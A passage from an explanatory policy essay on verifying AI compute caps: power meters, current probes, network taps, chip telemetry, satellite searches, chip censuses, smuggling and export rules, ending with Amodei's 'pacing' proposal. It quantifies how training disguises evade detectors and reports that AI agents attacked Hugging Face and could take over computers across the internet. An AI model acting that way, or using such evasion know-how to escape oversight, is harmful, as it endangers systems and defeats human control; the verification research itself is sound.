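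Scher thinks the researchers and the larger experiments would be easiest to observe. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, few enough that a secret project might struggle to recruit unnoticed. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need a lot of compute. The early work is much harder to see. Researchers developed around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

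He lists 28 possible measures and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. One model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays them 10–30% of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, he favours automated code review, which could flag banned work without showing trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Inspectors could also examine the code for training runs in monitored data centres. A secret project might invent a new method on a few chips, but using it in a large run at a monitored data centre would risk discovery.

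Some of these measures could start soon, but checking how chips are used would first require a lot of research. Scher also warns that governments could abuse intrusive monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but he calls this figure speculative.

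A secret project now needs both experts and chips. Once AI systems can do the research, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so there may be few employees to interview or to turn whistleblower. Monitoring would be easier to justify, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's messages. But a model needs relatively few chips to run, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly all chips to be highly confident that no secret project exists.

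Scher therefore wants governments to prevent the training of models that can automate AI research. They might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of the training data and require low scores on tests of research skill. Low scores would again be weak evidence. The rule might also come late, because AI companies already report that their models speed up internal research, and Barnett points out that nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

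## Can inspectors check what a declared data centre is computing?

To enforce a cap on training compute, inspectors have to find out what particular chips are doing. This is easier in a declared facility, a data centre that its owner has reported to the inspecting authority. The owner may say that the facility runs only inference, or only training that the rules permit. Inspectors can enter the building, but they must check that claim while the owner controls the software and most of the hardware.

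One approach is compute accounting. Inspectors calculate how much work the chips could have done, subtract the declared work they have confirmed, and ask whether a forbidden run could fit into the remainder:

unexplained compute = (chips × operations per second × seconds) − confirmed work.

Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If inspectors confirm 95% of this computation, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP remain unexplained each month. That would be enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest published cap, in about two months, and for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20. A check may therefore be accurate enough to enforce a high cap but not a low one.

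Three reports survey the possible checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China might check on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers: features built into chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report, examines which kinds of agreement states could verify. The layers that rely on people rather than equipment need little preparation, but their success depends on how many employees know about a breach and how loyal they are.

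| Check | What it measures | Hardware that inspectors must trust | Secrets at risk | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing chips | Number of chips, and whether any leave | Their own seals | Size and layout of the site | Counting is possible now; tamper-proof enclosures need development |
| Cameras and inspectors | Movement of equipment | Their own cameras | Whatever staff and screens are in view | Possible now |
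| Power meters and probes | Power or current over time | Their own meters | Rough pattern of work; fast probes may reveal more | Tested in simulation and on single chips |
| Network taps | Data entering and leaving | Their own parts of a shared device | Fingerprints of data at first, originals in later checks | Design only |
| On-chip records | The chip's own readings | The owner's chips | Pattern of use, but no weights or training data | Readings exist; protection against forgery does not |
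| Re-running declared work | Whether the work was real and what it cost | A data centre that both sides trust | Models, data and code | Needs years of preparation |

### Counting chips and limiting their connections

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart. The count gives them the first term of the accounting formula but doesn't show what the chips are computing. Chips could also confirm their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The time each reply takes shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. This would avoid a visit and reveal only the general location, but it would probably require new chips or an added processor with better security than today's.

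Inspectors cannot check only the largest sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips might contribute to a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart's most practical idea is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Slow links can still carry answers to users, which are short text. Training across groups is much harder, because the chips must keep exchanging corrections to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of corrections takes about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The method needs physical access and monitoring but no access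 to code, and they think minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough.

A group of 128 chips could still train a smaller model on its own. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, it would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP but only seven or eight months to reach 10²⁴. Limiting the connections between groups would therefore help enforce a high cap on training compute much better than a low one.

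### The rhythm of training in a power meter

When thousands of chips train one model together, they all calculate for a moment, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange results, drawing less. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A data centre that answers users' requests has no such rhythm, because requests of different lengths start and finish all the time. Inspectors could fit a meter to the incoming supply and look for the rhythm without seeing any code or data.

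In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated readings. The beat drifts because every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for hours. They therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking a drifting signal. In each test, the method had to distinguish a data centre dominated by one large training run from one dominated by inference, using five minutes of readings. Both had smaller training jobs in the background.

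With the alarm threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every undisguised run when the beat drifted moderately and 96% when it drifted most. One standard test for a fixed beat detected only 23% of these runs when the drift was moderate. A simple meter taking two readings a second was enough for the tracker, provided that each reading averaged the power over half a second or less.

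At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, an honest operator would still set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from many windows, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% for a whole day.

The simulations also included operators who tried to hide the beat, using eight kinds of disguise at various strengths. In 43 of 46 settings, the tracker still detected at least 95% of the training windows. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of them, but the combined test caught 87% of these runs within a day. Running the test for longer would not have caught most of the others, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not grow on average.

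Disguise also made training less efficient when Kimpson and colleagues tested it on a small model, with 30 million parameters, trained on one chip. With the most effective disguise, training needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after they tuned it to suit the disguise. A different disguise needed 267% more, the highest figure they report, but the combined test caught it every time within six hours. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore consider the figure for the most effective disguise, if it holds for large models.

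Nearly doubling the compute bill would deter many companies, but the penalty shrinks as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, algorithmic progress would offset a 93% penalty in three to four months. At Tadepalli's central estimate of a 2.5-fold fall each year, it would take about nine months.

Nobody has tested the tracker on a real data centre, which is the main weakness of this evidence. Operators treat detailed power readings as proprietary. The simulated training follows published measurements of real hardware, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against measured readings. If real inference has a more regular rhythm than they assumed, false alarms will be more common. Bulk evaluation of a model, for instance, may repeat similar batches of work at regular intervals.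 In a separate test, loads that had a training-like rhythm but involved no training set off their detectors at least 97% of the time.

Experiments on one chip cannot settle the question, because the chip has no others to exchange results with. On one A100, an older Nvidia chip, the beat changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. The main simulation also assumes that the building's electrical equipment passes the beat to the meter unchanged. When the simulated equipment strongly damped the beat near the middle of the expected range, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

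### How much computing a power reading can rule out

If the rules permit some training, inspectors need to know how much computing took place as well as whether there was a beat, because a permitted run has one too. The electricity bill alone can't tell them the amount, because different operations use different amounts of energy.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how serious this problem is. The total energy a chip uses is

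E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀,

where C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations, r₁ and r₂ are the average energy per operation, and E₀ is the energy the chip uses for everything else. A meter measures only E. On A100 chips, r₁ ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules within a single number format, depending mostly on the values that the chip was multiplying. Two honest runs with the same number of operations could therefore differ by a factor of two in the energy they spend on them.

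Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they express capacity in the declared number format, and the chip can do simpler arithmetic faster. This is an upper bound that may be impossible to reach with any single schedule, but in a trial they hid work equal to 41% of capacity from the energy test.

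Inspectors could lower the bound to 34% by re-running the declared work and measuring its energy use themselves, but only if they also knew how fast the operator's chip was running. No method for measuring that speed is ready to deploy, and without it, re-running the work hardly improves on the meter alone. Two further assumptions, about the kind of undeclared work and the chip's background power use, lower the bound to 5.9%. Kimpson and colleagues have done the calculation only for a single chip. If 5.9% held for a whole data centre, it would still leave a gap at least as large as the 5% in the accounting example.

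### Probes on individual chips

Inspectors can get a clearer signal by measuring the current flowing into each chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models in training and inference, and of 25 other workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models not in its training data.

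Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training. When the classifier had learned only from the other kinds of disguise, it caught at least 99% of the recordings for each of three kinds, but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights raised this to at least 98%. Since they introduced the rule to deal with this disguise, the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the method would catch a new one. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%.

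Another approach is to learn what the declared work looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that identifying work from power readings would probably be difficult against a determined state, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's own system. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the approach on an H200 GPU. He recorded its current for 23.4 hours and fitted a detector only to idle time and declared inference. On the test day, the detector detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

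Most of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, so the actual false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as six an hour. The model had only 168 million parameters, whereas a commercial data centre may serve many large models under changing loads. Checks against a recording from one session also wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

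The detector depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of work, they usually get so many alarms that they notice the omission. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the detector may raise no alarm during hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the detector with known training runs that closely resemble the declared work.

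He also ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's earlier detector on his recordings. One labelled all the declared prompt processing as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one hidden training run. The 97% accuracy therefore did not hold when the workload changed, even on the same type of chip. Learning the declared work on site avoids this problem, but inspectors would have to do it for everything the facility runs.

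Probes can also expose secrets. Earlier researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and even its weights. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second, but their results changed little when they sampled 256 times more slowly. Inspectors could probably use a much slower probe and learn less about the owner's model, although nobody has measured how much less.

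### Fingerprinting the network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap, a device that intercepts data, on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap would compute hashes of the traffic, short codes that identify the data without revealing it. Inspectors would receive the hashes, and the owner would keep the original data. Inspectors could later pick some hashes and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work produced it.

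They do not have to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* at random, they find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96% chance of detecting false reports that make up only 0.1% of the records.

Rival states would normally hesitate to trust the processor that computes the hashes, since each might suspect the other of tampering with it. In the proposed device, each side supplies some of the parts. Optical splitters give both sides a copy of the signal, so the owner can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the owner has not altered the hashes. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs.

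Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it harder to get the results of hidden training out of the building, but only if the building has no other connection to the outside. It would not detect the training directly.

Some information could still leak, because inspectors cannot yet reproduce a model's outputs exactly and have to tolerate small differences. For a fully used data centre with 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst-case leak of about 40 megabits a second. At that rate, someone could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making outputs exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has already released software meant to do this for a large commercial model.

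Inspectors could observe training directly through taps between the chips inside a data centre. Baker and colleagues believe engineers could add some versions of these taps to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware.

### The chips' own records

AI chips already report readings such as power use, temperature and memory use. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second from nine types of Nvidia chip, over 1,404 runs totalling about 117 chip-hours. A classifier using these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to model weights or training data.

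Even this accuracy would produce many false alarms at a large site. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training, so at a data centre with 10,000 chips and no training under way, it would flag about 300 chips in a typical half-minute window. Inspectors would need to combine readings over time and across chips before sending anyone to investigate.

Rahman and Tajdari also ran a five-round contest between a monitor and an evader, with 20 families of disguise. The classifier's average accuracy was 95.2% against external strategies that were new to it. Detection of unfamiliar disguises ranged from 59% to 100% in the first round, depending on the disguise. It was lowest in the last round, at 43–87%, when the disguises' designers knew how the classifier worked. After training on examples of the disguises, the classifier recognised all of them. It caught at least 99.6% of disguises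 that spread the work over several chips, which matter more for frontier training.

These results depend on the readings being genuine. At present the owner's software collects the readings, so a dishonest owner could supply false ones. A reliable system would need protected counters, signed messages and monitoring software that the owner cannot replace. External probes avoid the problem because the inspectors own them, but someone has to install them at every monitored server.

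Secure areas inside the chip could in principle record more exactly which code and data the chip used. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this still needs research and development, and current versions suit checks on a single chip better than checks on a whole frontier training run. Baker and colleagues add that states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

### Re-running a sample of the work

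Inspectors can also repeat part of the declared work on a trusted machine. If the result matches, they know the work was real and can subtract its compute from the total. This check alone cannot find undeclared work, so inspectors still need a chip count and some measure of how busy the chips were.

The trusted machine has to resemble the owner's. Kimpson and colleagues found that four A100s of the same type used the same amount of energy to within 2–3%, but they did not compare different chip generations or cooling systems.

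A larger difficulty is that the owner must hand over the model, data and code, and neither side would want to send these to a building that its rival controls. Scher and Thiergart call for a data centre that all parties trust not to leak them, but describe such shared infrastructure as "a tall order". The main proposal from Harack and colleagues relies on a data centre of this kind. Simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres would collect evidence, and the jointly verified data centre would analyse it without showing the contents to either side.

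### When training consists largely of inference

Most of these detectors rely on a difference between training and inference, which is less useful when a model is trained by reinforcement learning. The model first makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the weights to favour the successful attempts. Only the second step has the pattern that the detectors look for.

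When a developer trains a model on its own output, generating the text can take more time than learning from it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, but a chip performs far fewer operations a second while generating because it constantly has to fetch data from memory. If it performs a tenth as many operations a second as it does while learning, generation takes 20 units of time for every six of learning, or 77% of the total. The share is higher if the developer discards some attempts before the learning step.

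While a model generates answers during reinforcement learning, the chips do the same kind of work as chips that serve customers. A power meter could therefore stop detecting the once-a-second fluctuation of training for long periods, even if the operator wasn't trying to hide anything. The 2026 studies tested ordinary training and fine-tuning, so their detection rates may not apply to reinforcement learning.

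Better sensors would not fully solve this, because it is unclear what the compute cap covers. A facility might truthfully declare that it runs only inference while a developer uses its outputs to train a model elsewhere. If the cap covers all the compute that went into the model, the facility's inference should count toward it. Inspectors would then need to know how the outputs were used, which power readings don't show. Network records and re-running computations could help, since they provide evidence about the content of the work.

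### When the checks could be ready

The three surveys differ less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many AI agreements even if the need arose very soon, although most of the methods first require years of research. Harack and colleagues say states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expect that operators could get round the chip-based and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

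The surveys differ mainly in how much intrusion they expect states to accept. Scher and Thiergart rely on inspectors' physical access to make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same data centres for secret work, which rules out much of that access. A state that refuses to let foreign inspectors near its military computing would have to wait for the technology or leave those chips outside the agreement. The surveys broadly agree on the technology, but they are less independent than they look, because Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues.

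The 2026 experiments have answered, for single chips, some of the questions raised in the surveys. The next step for power meters is a trial on a real cluster with an external meter. Kimpson and colleagues have planned this trial but do not yet have the hardware.

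## Could enough chips be hidden to break a compute limit?

Meters, probes and network taps work only in buildings that inspectors know about. A developer or government that wanted to exceed a cap could use hidden capacity, meaning AI chips outside any reporting or inspection system.

Koonin thinks inspectors would have nothing to look for. Nuclear weapons programmes need enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which satellites and inspectors can find. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but suppliers can screen DNA orders, and large trials leave traces. Koonin considers AI the hardest of the three to detect, with "no physical signature to detect, no material to interdict, no facility to inspect". He writes that the laboratory could be a bedroom or a bunker, and that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips looks just like forecasting the weather.

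Training that model in a bedroom would be impractical. If it learned from 15 trillion tokens, its training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need 500 years. A thousand such chips could finish in six months, but they would draw about a megawatt, far more than a bedroom could supply. Governments can also block access to the chips, as the United States has been trying to do since 2022.

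Koonin's claim is more plausible for small operations, such as running a copy of a finished model. He is also right that a building's exterior doesn't show what the computers inside are doing, though Gargiulo and Kulp's probes could often reveal this once attached to a chip. His claim is wrong about frontier training today, but it becomes more accurate as the necessary training run gets smaller.

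### Three tasks for enforcement

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory tried to work out how many hidden chips it would take to break a compute limit. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips.

Monitoring known chips remains almost as reliable when the forbidden run is smaller, because inspectors watch each chip and can cut the power to the whole building as a last resort. Tracking new chips also remains fairly reliable, because an authority can register each one at the factory. Finding hidden chips gets much harder, because small sites resemble many more ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the run size below which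 a measure stops working, and they expect the search for hidden chips to reach that point first.

If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, instead of having to keep searching for new chips that had leaked out. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips through the supply chain than look for secret data centres.

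### What satellites can find

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. It could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large chillers that would look out of place there. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the whole site fits inside a shipping container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because many more data centres draw similar amounts of power. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, compared with an estimated 335 to 1,325 that draw more than 10 megawatts.

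Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts. The evidence for that figure is thin, because it comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the classifier wasn't tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find smaller sites. Inspectors would still need the right to go inside a site to establish whether it trains AI, because a large site may be mining cryptocurrency instead. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing hundreds of megawatts.

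These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be hard to conceal. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that the seabed, one suggested hiding place, is a comparatively unlikely route, though some risk remains.

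People may reveal hidden chips that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add sting operations against illegal chip dealers to the usual interviews and whistleblower programmes. They expect whistleblowers to come forward because states would probably sign such an agreement only when many people were already worried about AI. That assumption seems less safe in a country that punishes leaks severely.

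### How long a hidden site would need

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that speed, a site with N chips needs

time = C / (N × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

to perform C operations. Ten thousand chips therefore reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. The table repeats the sum for capabilities whose compute requirement has fallen threefold and ninefold.

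| Training compute needed | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 7.9 years | 290 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁶, after a threefold fall | 2.6 years | 96 days | 10 days |
| 10²⁶, after a ninefold fall | 320 days | 32 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵, after a threefold fall | 96 days | 10 days | 1 day |
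| 10²⁵, after a ninefold fall | 32 days | 3 days | 8 hours |

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is fairly easy to police, because a site just small enough to avoid satellite detection would need almost eight years to break it. The same site could break a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. The compute requirement would fall ninefold in a little under a year at Ho's estimate of efficiency gains, or in about two and a half years at Tadepalli's.

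In a post about the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten say that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That threshold doesn't account for how long the chips run. Training takes a total amount of computation, which a cheat can reach with fewer chips by running them for longer. Over three years, 10,000 chips could perform almost 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not far below Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. The size of the training runs that an agreement can prevent at a hidden site therefore depends on how long the agreement is supposed to last.

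More efficient chips make the problem worse, because whether satellites can detect a site depends on its power use and heat. If chips did twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days. Several sites too small to detect might also share a training run, and their combined computing could then exceed that of the largest site that could be hidden.

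### The chip census

Inspectors can also start from the total number of chips and trace where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten use a census in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These numbers appear to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total.

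Of the other 4.5 million, the census assigns 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Most of those owners are probably not hiding anything. Among them, Epoch AI lists small cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that run their own models, and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would still be enough for a hundred sites at the 10,000-chip limit.

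The census can be off by about as much. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed around a million H100-equivalents from its total after finding it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. That 5% error is respectable for research based on company accounts and analysts' estimates, but it is a hundred times the size of the site that inspectors would be looking for.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the world's stock. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) described an earlier dataset that covered 10–20%. Both projects used public sources and concentrated on big sites, so the chips they missed aren't necessarily hidden. Outsiders can also learn a good deal about Chinese facilities. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's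 largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

An agreement would have to start with a much better count of chips, and soon, because the stock is growing quickly. The census covers chips sold by the end of 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google. If inspectors lost track of 1% of those, 20,000 H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for.

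### Why new chips are easier to track

A handful of companies control the steps that every advanced AI chip goes through. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make almost all of the most advanced processors. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed them data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC of comparable scale for this step.

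An authority could therefore record each chip at the factory and track it through testing and packaging until workers install it at a monitored site. It could refuse transfers to anyone outside the system and close any factory whose owner wouldn't cooperate. If tracking failed completely, governments could stop production, because so few factories make the chips. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't realistic today, and even a future one would be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

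China is building its own supply chain, so this system would need Chinese participation. A shortage of memory currently limits Chinese production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that with Chinese memory alone it might stay at around 1% through 2028. Even 1% matters, because it amounts to 10,000 H100-equivalents for every million that Nvidia ships. Chinese memory production should also grow considerably by 2030, which would make a system based only on foreign suppliers less useful.

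### What smuggling shows

American export controls have already tested how well a government can keep track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. One started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legitimate channels. The researchers reduced this figure for false or failed cases, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected. They based that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is an informed guess. The other estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The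 medians were 530,000 and about 700,000, which is reasonably close for such different methods, although both used some of the same press reports.

Customs records provide a separate check on smuggling estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the largest criminal case, $2.5 billion of servers contained roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents passing through Malaysia alone.

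The export controls were weak while this smuggling was happening. For more than two years, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so dealers could advertise. A treaty that China joined and enforced would be harder to evade than these controls were. Many of the smuggled chips are hidden only from the US government, and the Chinese government could presumably find and declare them.

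Even so, the margin for error is small. Suppose an agreement worked ten times as well and only 66,000 H100-equivalents went missing. A buyer who assembled them at one site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 44 days. Assembling them would be difficult, since many Chinese dealers handled a few hundred chips at a time, but some of the alleged schemes involved tens of thousands.

The criminal cases also show how slowly investigators work. In October 2026, federal agents arrested a California businessman accused of sending more than $300 million of Nvidia servers to China. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, in 2024, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.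 The department put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026. The official statement on the criminal investigation announced no charges against Megaspeed. A prosecution two years later may deter other smugglers, but by then 10,000 hidden chips could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP twice.

Comparing sales records with satellite images might have raised the alarm sooner in the $2.5 billion case, in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty. The servers' official buyer, a company in Bangkok, would have needed about 100 megawatts of data centre space for them, which American officials say it didn't have, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia rejects the criticism and says that a start-up's growth plans are no warning sign. But a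 100-megawatt site is ten times the smallest size that satellites can reliably find, so an agency making the comparison could have asked where the site was.

### Rules on where chips go

The United States tightened its controls on November 16, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the rule also covers chips that never enter China. Data centres anywhere that use controlled American chips need permission to rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, and must check who owns their customers.

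The rental limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. That many chips would take 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a year to perform 10²⁵.

Congress may also require chipmakers to track their chips. The Chip Security Act would make them verify the location of advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users. The verification methods in the draft range from company statements and inspections to signals from the chip. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, Bloomberg, December 4) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, along with a measure against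 exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Neither measure is law yet, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the legislation, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

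Nvidia's actions since then support Foster. On November 30, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to install its location software, and that it would inspect chips after delivery. It has not said what happens to customers who refuse. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software already covers more than 100,000 processors, which is on the order of 1% of the world's stock. Smuggled chips are more likely than other untracked chips to have been kept out of the system deliberately, so an agreement would still need a search for chips that left the factory before tracking began.

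## How much would a slowdown help alignment?

Even if every developer obeyed a limit on chips, it would only gain time, which helps alignment only if researchers use it to learn something useful. Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense for this reason. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks that current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

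### What Amodei proposes

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

By "pacing", Amodei means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting training. Developers would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five elements:

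- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally;
- mandatory outside testing, with a government power to block releases and internal training;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI;
- pacing of the frontier itself.

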